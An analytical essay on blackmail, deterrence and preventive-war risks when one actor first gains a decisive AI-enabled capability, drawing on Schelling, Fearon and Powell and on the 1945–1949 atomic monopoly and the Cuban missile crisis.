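# Blackmail and escalation when one actor is first to hold a dangerous AI-enabled capability

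## How threats work, and why a lead can start a war

The first actor to obtain a destructive capability can, for a time, do harm that nobody can answer in kind. The United States held that position with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. Artificial intelligence may create such positions again, because a system that matches or exceeds skilled people at research, engineering or hacking could give its owner weapons that rivals lack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that a state that alone had very capable AI might, among other things, design "wonder weapons", carry out devastating cyber-attacks or interfere in other countries' politics, though it notes that all of this is speculative. The holder could also be a company, or a small group with a weapon of mass harm.

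Such a lead brings two dangers. Its holder, the first mover, may use it to extort others, and those others may attack before it arrives if they see it coming. Most of the theory on these dangers comes from the study of nuclear weapons and the causes of war, and is much older than modern AI. In that theory, being stronger does not guarantee that an actor gets what it wants.

### Deterrence and compellence

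Much of the vocabulary for discussing threats comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Its opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, separates brute force from coercion. An army that seizes a province by brute force needs only to be stronger than the defenders. Coercion means threatening harm to get another party to act, or not act, so it depends on what the victim wants and fears. A threat works best when nobody has to carry it out, so a lack of violence doesn't prove that there was no coercion. Denmark, for example, came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, and Schelling's explanation was that the prospect of violence had made the Danes submit.

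The distinction matters for a first mover because much of what it might want requires the victim's cooperation. A weapon that can wreck a country's power grid cannot make that country's engineers run the grid for someone else or make its government sign a treaty, so the holder has to use threats to get those things.

Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from doing something, while compellence, a term Schelling coined in *The Art of Commitment*, is a threat meant to make someone do something or give something up. Compellence is commonly called blackmail when the demand is extortionate. Schelling illustrated the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across the road only has to stay there, and the other driver decides whether to collide. But a driver who wants to clear the road by threatening to ram the parked car has to go so fast that he can no longer stop, and has to reach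 that speed while the other driver still has time to move.

Compellence is harder for other reasons too. It needs a deadline, or the victim can put off complying indefinitely, but a deadline that is too short makes compliance impossible. It also needs a stopping point, because "go back" leaves open how far, unlike "stop where you are". And often the only way to make the threat believable is to start the punishment and continue it until the victim gives in, so the punisher must be able to bear it too.

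That last condition is a problem for owners of very destructive weapons. A deterrent tripwire can threaten ruin far out of proportion to what it protects, because if the threat works the explosion never happens. Threatening somebody with a large bomb to make them move works less well because, as Schelling put it, nobody believes the threat until the bomb is thrown, and by then the damage is done. Milder pressure can work better. When French troops occupied part of northern Italy in 1945 against Allied plans, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies until it withdrew. The French depended on those supplies, so they withdrew.

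The historical record fits this account. *When Do Threats Work?*, Reid Pauly's introduction to the 2025 book *The Art of Coercion*, gives success rates for American threats of 18, 29 or 31 percent, depending on how one counts. Stronger states in general have achieved their compellent aims in only 36 percent of cases. These figures probably understate the effect of strength, because they leave out cases where a state gave way before anyone made a threat. Even so, they are low for states that could badly hurt their targets.

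### Capability, credibility and assurance

A demand backed by a threat works only if the threatener can do the harm (capability) and the target believes it would do so if refused (credibility). The threat must also carry an implied promise that the harm will not follow if the target complies (assurance). "One more step and I shoot" stops a man only if he also believes he won't be shot once he stops.

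In deterrence, the target is assured that he won't be shot if he stays put, and each day that he stays put and nobody shoots helps confirm it. Compellence lacks this daily confirmation. Someone who says "move back a mile and I won't shoot" must also persuade the target that a demand for a second mile will not follow. Ordinary blackmailers know this difficulty, as Schelling remarked. A blackmailer who has taken the money usually still has the photographs and can demand more.

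An overwhelming lead increases the holder's capability. It usually makes the holder's threats more credible too, because the holder risks little by acting, although some scholars argue that a threat that can be carried out without risk or sacrifice reveals little about how much the threatener cares. But a lead weakens assurance. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that power strengthens a state's threats but weakens its promises of restraint, so a powerful state needs a record of holding back when others have complied.

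They tested the idea on a nationally representative sample of Americans, who read about a hypothetical confrontation with China. The scenarios varied in how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past. When China was more powerful, people found its threats more believable and its assurances less so, though a record of restraint partly restored the assurances' credibility. People were most willing to accept China's demand when they believed both the threat and the assurance. Because the participants were ordinary citizens answering a survey, not leaders facing an ultimatum, the experiment is better evidence of how people reason about power and promises than of what governments would do.

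Pauly studied Iraq's defiance through recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, which American forces captured in 2003. Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War, but over the following decade its leaders concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that the choice was to "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and on those terms he preferred to defy. Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003. The invasion of Iraq that year had made Western threats as believable as they could be, but he still asked for guarantees, and the deal closed only after the United States and Britain had worked hard to give them. Anyone who receives a first mover's promises will remember that American and British aircraft helped to topple Qaddafi eight years after that deal.

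Pauly argues that targets have good reasons to fear punishment even after they yield, despite the standard reply that a coercer would have no reason to punish them because doing so also hurts the coercer. The coercer may have other demands and use the same punishment to enforce those. A second enemy may strike regardless, and a concession can reveal secrets that invite new threats. The standard reply is also weakest when the coercer has an overwhelming lead, because punishing the target would then hurt the coercer very little.

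A dominant power can still win concessions, because a frightened enough target will accept a poor assurance. In 2003 Iran cut back its work on nuclear weapons under severe threat, although nobody had tried to reassure it. But it gave up only part of the programme and moved the rest into forms it could more easily deny. A first mover that relies on fear alone should expect roughly the same result.

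### The commitment problem

The fear of later demands also explains why rivals might attack a state before it gains its lead. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why sensible leaders fight when war destroys things both sides value, so that some peaceful division would always leave both better off. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and gains by bluffing about them. The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it once it has grown stronger.

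In a simple example, states A and B dispute something worth 1 a year for five years. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.5, and the winner would take everything. If B fights now, it wins with probability 0.5, so it expects 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 = 2.0. But A is about to acquire a new weapon. If B waits a year, its chance of winning falls to 0.1, and with four years of the prize left, it would expect 0.1 × 4 − 0.5 = −0.1 from war. B would then rather accept nothing than fight, so A will offer it nothing. A can foresee an attack now and offer B the whole prize this year to prevent it, but that is worth only 1. So B attacks, although a binding agreement to share equally would have given each side 2.5.

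| What B gets | War costs each side 0.5 | War costs each side 3 |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks now | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| B waits, with the whole prize this year and nothing afterwards | 1 | 1 |
| Equal split that binds both sides | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The result holds even if A is not greedy in the later years. Suppose B could set the terms next year. A could still expect 0.9 × 4 − 0.5 = 3.1 from fighting, so it would refuse anything less, which leaves 0.9 for B. Adding this year's prize gives B 1.9, which is less than the 2.0 it could expect from fighting now.

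Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalized this into a condition. Bargaining breaks down when the amount one side can secure by force rises, from one period to the next, by more than the surplus that peace would save. In the example, A's amount rises by 1.1, from 2.0 to 3.1. The surplus is the whole prize less what the two sides can secure by fighting today, 5 − (2.0 + 2.0) = 1.0. (The example leaves out Powell's discounting of future gains.) A slower shift or a more destructive war would have left room for a deal.

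The right-hand column of the table shows a more destructive war, in which each side loses 3 whoever wins. Attacking would bring B −0.5, so it holds off. A secure second-strike capability, meaning the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, calms rivals in the same way. It makes war so destructive for them that a shift in the balance of power is no longer worth fighting over. (Whether AI could take that security away is a separate dispute.) The peace may still be unfair, because B would rather accept nothing than fight such a war. B is protected from A's demands by the losses that A would suffer too. If war made each side lose more than 3.6, A would on average end up worse off by fighting next year, even with a 90% chance of winning.

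In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. This can happen even if neither side is malicious or mistaken. In the example, both know all the numbers and would like to avoid the war. Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders watched Russian military power grow and feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise moderation, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so it was hardly worth making. In Fearon's reading, the preventive motive made Berlin much more willing to risk war but did not cause the First World War by itself. He also suggested that a rising state could give away or limit some of its new strength so that rivals have less to fear.

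In a contest over AI, nobody knows the numbers. Patell and Guest note that America's rivals may doubt that AI can deliver a crushing lead at all, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one against them. Such doubts make war less likely, but in the example they have to be strong. If B thinks A's weapon may fail and leave the odds even, it prefers to wait only when it puts the chance of success below one in three. But because a rival acts on what it believes, an AI project that would never have produced a decisive weapon could still provoke an attack. Researchers differ widely on how likely that is.

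### Preventive, pre-emptive and inadvertent war

B's attack in the example is preventive, meaning that it aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack responds to a strike that the attacker believes is imminent. The two call for different remedies, because evidence that no strike is imminent does little to reassure a state that fears its rival's future strength.

Fearon pictured pre-emption as two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that two states dispute a prize worth 1, that war costs each of them 0.1, and that whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.7. Each can then expect 0.6 from a surprise attack, and no split of the prize gives both that much. If striking first wins only 55 percent of the time, each expects 0.45 from attacking, so both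 do better with an equal split. Powell showed that this is a faster form of the commitment problem, since a state that passes up the first strike gives its rival the advantage.

Fear can add to the temptation to strike first. Schelling warned that if the other side believes an attack is coming whatever it does, it has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner. He also described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side's nervousness feeds the other's. Scholars dispute how far this can go between clear-headed opponents. Fearon thought that two states that both preferred peace could settle the matter by talking. He also noted that in July 1914, Europe's leaders greatly overrated the offensive, yet did not worry about the advantage of striking first until late in the crisis. He concluded that first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

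Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict worsens through accident, misreading or lost control, without any leader choosing it. New technology may make this more likely by shortening the time leaders have to decide and by creating unexpected situations, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The same work describes how widespread sensors, AI that sifts intelligence data and accurate conventional missiles could together endanger mobile nuclear launchers without anyone using a nuclear weapon. A government that lost contact with some of its launchers during a crisis would have to guess whether the cause was a fault, a limited operation or the start of an attempt to disarm it.

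A single crisis can contain all three. B, worried about next year, sabotages a laboratory. A mistakes the sabotage for the start of a larger attack and strikes first, starting a war that neither government wanted.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Writers on AI call the largest kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", a definition quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). More recent definitions put less emphasis on conquest. Patell and Guest define it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely.

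A decisive strategic advantage has to be kept, which is a demanding condition that the American atomic monopoly did not meet, since it lasted four years. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry observes that domination may also be much harder to achieve than a threat of destruction, because the holder might have to be safe from every existing or future attack. An actor can therefore be well placed for blackmail while far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

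*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects the routes that believers in such an advantage have proposed. Most start with AI systems that take over AI research, so that a small lead compounds until nobody can catch up. The leader would then reach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, and turn it into military power. The proposed means include new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences good enough to undermine mutually assured destruction, cyber-attacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, huge coordinated drone swarms, and automated factories that multiply output. The leader could use these to stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force.

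Another proposed route to a decisive advantage is economic growth. Forethought asks whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow the rest of the world without acting aggressively towards anyone. Rivals would face no ultimatum or new weapon, but they would still face the prospect of peace on whatever terms the leader later set, which is what drives B to attack in the example.

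## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American atomic monopoly is the clearest case of one state alone holding a revolutionary weapon. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more in August. The Soviet Union, its wartime ally and soon its main rival, first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. In the four years between, American leaders had much to bargain over, including the governments of Eastern Europe and the future of Germany, but the bomb gained them few concessions, if any.

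### Few bombs, and few aircraft to carry them

The arsenal was smaller than even American war planners assumed. The table shows the stockpile figures that the Department of Energy later disclosed, the number of aircraft able to deliver the bombs, and the number of bombs that planners wanted for a war with the Soviet Union.

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Aircraft able to carry them | Bombs planners wanted |
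|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | – | 123 to 466 |
| 1946 | 9 | 30 to 35 | 196 |
| 1947 | 13 | 22 to 35 | – |
| 1948 | 50 | 30 to 35 until mid-year | – |
| 1949 | 170 | – | 133 |
| 1950 | 299 | about 256 in April | – |

In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, to cripple Soviet industry at the start of a war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought this was too many because fewer bombs would put each city out of action. The first joint war plan, in 1946, called for 196 bombs on 20 cities, when the United States had nine. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012), the planners had no reliable figures for the stockpile and wrongly assumed it was large. By early 1949 the current plan, code-named Trojan, needed 133 bombs for 70 cities, and the stockpile passed that number only in the year the monopoly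 ended.

Getting a bomb to its target was also difficult. The political scientist Paul Avey, in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, puts the number of usable bombers at 30 to 35 until mid-1948, all in one group in New Mexico, while Jacob Battle counts only 22 in 1947. The bombers needed bases abroad to reach Soviet cities. In 1948 a crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble a single bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, late that year, he ordered a mock attack, and no crew hit its target. In April 1950 Strategic Air Command (1950) reported that half of its 512 bombers could carry atomic bombs, but by then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

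*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), a secret study by six officers for the heads of the American armed services, concluded that Trojan would not win a war even if every bomb reached its target. The officers expected such an attack to cause up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity. But they did not expect the Soviet government to surrender, and they thought the bombing would make most of its people more willing to fight. They also thought it would not stop the Soviet army's first advance into Western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would slow that army later. They still favoured using the bomb early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

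The Soviet army mattered because it could take Western Europe in reply to an American atomic attack. It had about 175 divisions, by estimates Avey cites, while in March 1949 the Western powers could muster about ten to meet an attack. American policy-makers believed the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. Some of these estimates were too high, but the imbalance was real. The United States was nearly safe from attack at home but could still lose the allies and industries it most wanted to protect.

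### How long the monopoly would last

How hard a leader presses its advantage depends partly on how long it expects the advantage to last. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects American forecasts of when the Soviets would have a bomb. Groves, who knew more of the project's secrets than anyone, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. Two months earlier he had estimated ten. The physicist Leo Szilard thought six years, and his colleagues Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take five. In September 1948, eleven months before the first Soviet test, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest.

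Not everyone overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. Senator Arthur Vandenberg thought in December 1945 that two years might be enough, though within six months he too had moved to five. Forecasters were still saying "five years" in 1947 and 1949, without subtracting the time that had passed. They also seldom specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or an arsenal that could reach American cities.

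Groves overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb, partly because his organisation had secretly bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium. He also doubted that a country ruined by war could build a nuclear industry. The uranium shortage did slow the Soviet project, but Groves seems to have ignored the Soviet spies inside his own project, and he didn't allow for Stalin's readiness to put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population.

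### Bargaining with the bomb

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, changed his mind during 1945 about using the bomb as diplomatic leverage. In the spring he had called it a "master card" in diplomacy, and that summer he considered making political reform in Russia a condition of sharing control of it. By September he had decided that such a demand would backfire. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, he warned that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only deepen Soviet distrust. He wanted to approach Moscow directly and offer to stop making bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain would do the same. The cabinet was unenthusiastic, according to the history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information. Truman later took the question to the United Nations, where the Baruch Plan, the American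 proposal for international control, failed.

James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, was meanwhile testing the opposite approach. At the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, he wanted a say in the future of Romania and Bulgaria, which the Soviet army occupied. At a reception he told Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, that if the stalling continued he would pull "an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". Molotov joked back, as American Foreign Relations recounts, and conceded nothing. Radchenko, in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, quotes Stalin, who was in Moscow, advising Molotov to display "complete adamancy", since the Soviet Union would achieve nothing serious if it gave in to intimidation.

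Byrnes was half joking, and his remark was a weak attempt at compellence. He set no deadline, and hardly anyone could believe that the United States would start an atomic war over the government of Bulgaria. If Molotov had yielded, he would also have had no assurance that Byrnes wouldn't make the same threat at the next meeting.

Stalin did give ground elsewhere. In August 1945 he asked Truman to let Soviet troops occupy the north of Hokkaido, Japan's second-largest island, and his commanders prepared a landing for the 24th. Truman refused, and Stalin cancelled the landing on the 22nd. In 1946 he withdrew his troops from Iran, about two months after the agreed date, and dropped a demand to share control of the Turkish Straits.

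Historians disagree about how much the bomb influenced Stalin's decision to give up Hokkaido. Radchenko argues that he did so because the island lay outside the Allies' February 1945 agreement at Yalta, and he did not want to endanger what he had gained from that agreement. Avey sees a broader pattern of caution to which the bomb contributed. The bomb's effect on Truman is clearer. The American War Department had considered letting the Soviets have Hokkaido only months before Truman refused, and in Radchenko's account the bomb gave him the confidence to refuse. Refusing a rival's request is much easier than making the rival give up something it already holds, and the monopoly never weakened Stalin's control of Eastern Europe.

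Stalin's main response was to build a bomb. On 20 August 1945, while he was still weighing the Hokkaido landing, he set up a committee under Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief, to run a crash programme that used stolen information and prison labour. The Soviet Union also strengthened its air defences and campaigned abroad against atomic weapons, so that the Americans would lose more support if they used one.

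### Berlin and Korea

In 1948 the Soviet Union tried to coerce the Western powers, even though the United States had the atomic bomb and it did not. The Western powers were joining their zones of Germany into a new state, which Stalin saw as a serious threat. On 24 June Soviet forces completed a blockade of the land and water routes from the Western zones to Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. Stalin hoped the Americans would either reopen the question of Germany's future or abandon the city. The Americans and British supplied it by air instead.

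In July Washington announced that it would send sixty B-29s to Britain. B-29s had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but these planes could not carry atomic bombs, and none were sent with them. Soviet leaders probably knew this. Avey argues that they would have learned nothing new from the deployment in any case, because they already expected the Americans to use the bomb if war came.

Soviet leaders took care that the Berlin blockade did not lead to war. Their forces made no preparations for a campaign, and they let much of the trade between the Western sectors and the Soviet zone continue. They never jammed the airlift's radar, and Soviet officers kept helping to manage the air routes. In May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade in return for little more than a meeting of foreign ministers, and plans for a West German state went ahead. The American atomic monopoly had not deterred the blockade,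 although fear of an atomic war may well have limited it. Avey concedes that there is little direct evidence that the bomb influenced Soviet decisions during the crisis.

In the summer of 1948, American officials doubted that the bombers' flight had done much to settle the crisis. *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman 1988) found that by 1950 they remembered it as proof that atomic weapons could apply force without war. So they sent bombers again after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. The Soviet Union now had the bomb too, but the United States had a large lead in bombs and bombers.

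In July Truman approved sending B-29s to Britain with atomic bombs that lacked only their nuclear cores. The British cabinet agreed on the condition that the move could be made to look routine. Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, cared more about impressing the British, whose support in Asia he doubted, than about impressing Moscow.

At the end of the month Truman sent ten more atomic-capable bombers across the Pacific to Guam, perhaps to deter China from entering the war or invading Taiwan. One crashed in California carrying a bomb complete except for its core, killing the officer who was to command the force. Acheson was probably behind the leak of the deployment to the *New York Times*. China did not invade Taiwan, but it moved some of its best troops towards Korea and began preparing them to fight. The bombers had gone home before those troops crossed the border. Dingman could not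 establish that anyone in Beijing or Moscow had understood the signal. Because Truman had never stated a threat, he could withdraw the bombers without losing face, but the Chinese could also fail to recognise that he was making one.

### The case for preventive war

Because its atomic monopoly was bound to end, the United States in the late 1940s had the same reason to attack early as state B in the example of the commitment problem.

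The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, made the best-known case for using the American monopoly to threaten the Soviet Union. He believed that states with atomic bombs would sooner or later fight an atomic war unless a world authority took sole control of the weapons. He therefore argued that America should press the Soviet Union to accept such an authority while it alone had the bomb, and threaten war if the Soviets refused. In a talk at Westminster School in London in 1948, he described three possible futures: a war soon, which America would win; a war later, with atomic bombs on both sides; or submission. People have argued ever since about whether he was recommending war or only the threat of it. In a 1959 television interview, he said that he had expected the Soviets to give way, but admitted that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared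 to carry it out.

Russell's argument would be hard to dismiss if a two-sided atomic war really had been almost certain. No such war has happened, though he could not have known that. His argument also depended on the United States winning with bearable losses. In a private letter of 1948, he accepted that the Soviet army might overrun Western Europe and do irreparable damage there. He still thought the war worth fighting, though West Europeans might have disagreed. He was also asking Stalin to let outsiders control the weapon his government most wanted, and to trust the word of the state that was threatening him.

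Some American officers wanted to strike first too. In April 1950 General George Kenney, LeMay's predecessor, complained to the head of the Air Force that atomic retaliation would take too long to start, and called for a fresh look at preventive war. He disliked that term, saying, "It would not be a preventive war, because we are already at war." LeMay, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, made a narrower argument for pre-emption. He said he did not want to attack Russia tomorrow, but that America need not wait for the first blow once it could see one coming. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech.

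All three men made these arguments after the Soviet test, when the lead was visibly shrinking. Before the test, the United States had too few bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, and its intelligence service expected the monopoly to last into the 1950s, so waiting seemed to carry little risk. NSC 68, the government's secret strategy review of April 1950, rejected preventive war because an atomic attack alone would probably not make the Soviets capitulate or stop them from dominating most of Eurasia, and because most Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant. Truman shared some of that repugnance. He kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime and told his defence secretary in 1948 that he prayed he would never have to use them again, though he would if he had to.

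Soviet leaders were less sure of American restraint. After the Soviet test in August 1949, Stalin remarked that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or eighteen months later, an American one might have been "tested" on the Soviet Union. He did not announce the test, and Gordin suggests that one reason was to avoid provoking an attack before the Soviet Union had a stockpile. For a state catching up with a leader, the months between a first success and a usable arsenal may be the most dangerous.

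### Why the bomb bought so little

In public, Soviet leaders acted as if the bomb hardly mattered. Stalin said in 1946 that it was meant to frighten people "with weak nerves". Radchenko thinks this was close to his real opinion. The Soviet ambassador in Tokyo had reported that the newspapers exaggerated the damage at Hiroshima, and Stalin told a Polish colleague that armies, not atomic bombs, decide wars. In Radchenko's view, Stalin wanted a bomb mostly as a mark of great-power status.

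Avey gives considerable evidence that the Soviets only pretended to be indifferent to the American bomb. Andrei Gromyko, a senior Soviet diplomat, recalled generals with "their heads in their hands" at the thought of ten or fifteen bombs falling on the main cities. On 30 June 1948, six days after the blockade of Berlin was complete and before any B-29s had reached Britain, the Soviet leadership approved new anti-aircraft forces, chiefly for Moscow. In 1950 Stalin worried that even a few bombs could destroy the capital. Some of this evidence comes from memoirs, and the Soviets would have built some air defences anyway. But a government that wanted the bomb only for prestige would have had less reason to build them quickly, and on balance the evidence favours Avey.

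Soviet leaders were afraid but still conceded little, because they thought that showing fear would invite more demands. The historian David Holloway, whose judgement Avey adopts, concluded that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise. The bomb may have done some good as a deterrent. Winston Churchill claimed in 1949 that without it all of Europe would already be communist. No one can show this, since Stalin had other reasons to avoid a new war so soon after the last one.

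The shortage of bombs is only part of the explanation. The shortage was over by the summer of 1950, and the flights to Britain and Guam still produced no identifiable concession, though the Soviet Union also had a bomb by then. Soviet strength on the ground probably mattered more, because carrying out an atomic threat would have started a long war in which America's allies might be the first to fall. Few demands were worth such a war. It is hard to tell how much moral restraint added, because no American president of those years had the option of an atomic attack that looked decisive and likely to succeed with little loss.

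### If the weapon were cheap to copy and easy to deny

An AI-enabled weapon might be closer to software than to a bomb, for example a system that finds and exploits flaws in other countries' computer networks. Scarcity would then be a much weaker limit. Such a weapon needs no crew of 39 to assemble it, although each target may still take some preparation. It also needs no airfields in Britain, so no foreign cabinet has to agree to its use.

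Easy copying would shorten the lead of whoever first held an AI-enabled weapon. Soviet spies stole atomic bomb designs, but Stalin still had to find uranium and build an industry, while anyone who steals an AI program and has the computers to run it has the weapon. A holder that expects to lose its advantage within months has little time to bargain and more reason to use the weapon at once. Moral and political restraint would probably be weaker too. Truman could not have hidden an atomic attack, but a few officials might order a deniable AI-enabled attack that kills nobody directly and never have to defend it in public.

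Deniability is more useful for sabotage than for political blackmail. A state that demands a treaty or a troop withdrawal reveals who stands to gain. To be believed, it may also have to demonstrate the weapon, which gives the target a chance to find and repair the flaw. The target can feign indifference more easily than Stalin could, because a government can hide damage to a network but could not hide a ruined city. Once the victim knows who made the demand, it can retaliate by other means, as the Soviet Union could have done with its army in Europe. The threat of such retaliation would restrain a state that makes open political demands about as much as it restrained Truman, but it would have much less effect on a state that only wants to do damage in secret, or on a group with no territory to lose.

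## The Cuban missile crisis and the record of nuclear threats

By October 1962 the United States had lost its atomic monopoly but still had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,300 or so. The Soviet Union was even further behind in weapons that could reach the other side's homeland, with at most a few dozen missiles of sufficient range. The Cuban missile crisis is therefore a good test of whether superiority short of a monopoly makes blackmail work. The United States won its main demand, but it made a concession in return, and events that no leader had ordered could have started a war.

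### The demand and its price

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. The missiles would protect a new ally and cheaply narrow the American nuclear lead, because shorter-range missiles could hit American cities from Cuba. After an American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites, President Kennedy and his advisers debated in private for six days. On 22 October he publicly demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to keep out more weapons. He said he would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba as a Soviet attack on the United States.

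That last warning was deterrence, while the demand to remove the missiles was compellence. By Schelling's standards the demand was well made, because it specified what had to be removed and so had a clear limit. Kennedy could sustain the blockade for a long time and tighten it, and the troops gathering in Florida made an invasion believable, so the demand did not depend on anyone believing that he would start a nuclear war over Cuba.

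Khrushchev gave way on 28 October. In return, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, a report on documents released in Havana, Kennedy publicly pledged not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. The pledge provided the assurance that compellence needs, while the secret promise was a further concession. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had given the Soviet ambassador that promise the evening before and insisted on secrecy. The missiles were gone by the following spring. They had little military value, but an open trade would have suggested to America's allies that it bargained with their defences. Because the trade stayed secret for years, many people concluded that firmness alone had worked.

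### What no leader ordered

The most dangerous day was 27 October. Soviet submarines near the blockade line carried nuclear torpedoes, and the National Security Archive (2012) describes crews working in extreme heat with equipment that kept breaking down. American ships dropped small signalling charges to force one of them, B-59, to surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. According to the Lawrence Journal-World, another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, told him he could fire only if the hull had ruptured. Savitsky reversed the order and surfaced.

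How close the captain came to firing is uncertain. Sixty years later, History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger* described a commander who panicked after aggressive American tactics had blinded and disoriented him. According to the National Security Archive, Arkhipov confirmed only implicitly, in a 1997 talk in Moscow, that the captain could have used the torpedo. It is much clearer that the Americans did not know the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) recounts that the Navy forced another submarine to the surface on 31 October, three days after the settlement, unaware that it too was carrying one.

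Also on 27 October, an American U-2 collecting air samples near the North Pole lost its way and flew over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear-tipped missiles took off from Alaska to escort it home. Khrushchev later pointed out to Kennedy that at such a moment the Soviet Union might have mistaken the plane for a bomber. Soviet officers shot down another U-2 over Cuba without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand to bomb the battery responsible for any such attack, but Kennedy chose to wait.

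An American invasion of Cuba would have been more dangerous than Kennedy knew. Soviet nuclear warheads had reached the island on 4 October, and American intelligence never detected them there, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*. Soviet documents published in English by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the last warheads did not leave until 1 December.

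### Superiority, stakes or luck

Some of the people who lived through the crisis, and many scholars since, have credited American superiority for the outcome. They reason that the weaker state knows it would fare worse in a nuclear war, so it has more reason to back down (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued along these lines at the time, telling the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that America had the strategic advantage and that this was no time to run scared.

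In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig turned this into a theory of brinkmanship, in which nuclear superiority helps a state by making it more willing to run risks. Neither side would start a nuclear war on purpose, but each can hold out while the danger of an unintended one grows, and the side that can bear less risk gives way.

Suppose, for example, that winning the crisis is worth 1 to each side and backing down is worth 0. A side that holds out faces a probability *p* of nuclear war, in which it would lose *C*, and otherwise wins. Holding out is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*) × 1 is greater than *p* × *C*, so the highest risk it should accept is 1/(1 + *C*). If the superior side would lose 9 in a war and the inferior side 18, the superior side will accept a risk of up to 10 percent and the inferior side only about 5 percent. The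 inferior side should therefore back down first. But if the inferior side values winning twice as much, it will also accept up to 10 percent, and the superior side no longer has an advantage.

A second group of scholars therefore focuses on the stakes rather than on warheads. Missiles so close to Florida mattered more to the United States than to the Soviet Union. The United States also had overwhelming conventional forces around Cuba, so it could have removed the missiles without using nuclear weapons. Since nuclear superiority, higher stakes and local conventional strength all favoured the Americans, we cannot tell from the crisis which of them persuaded Khrushchev to withdraw the missiles.

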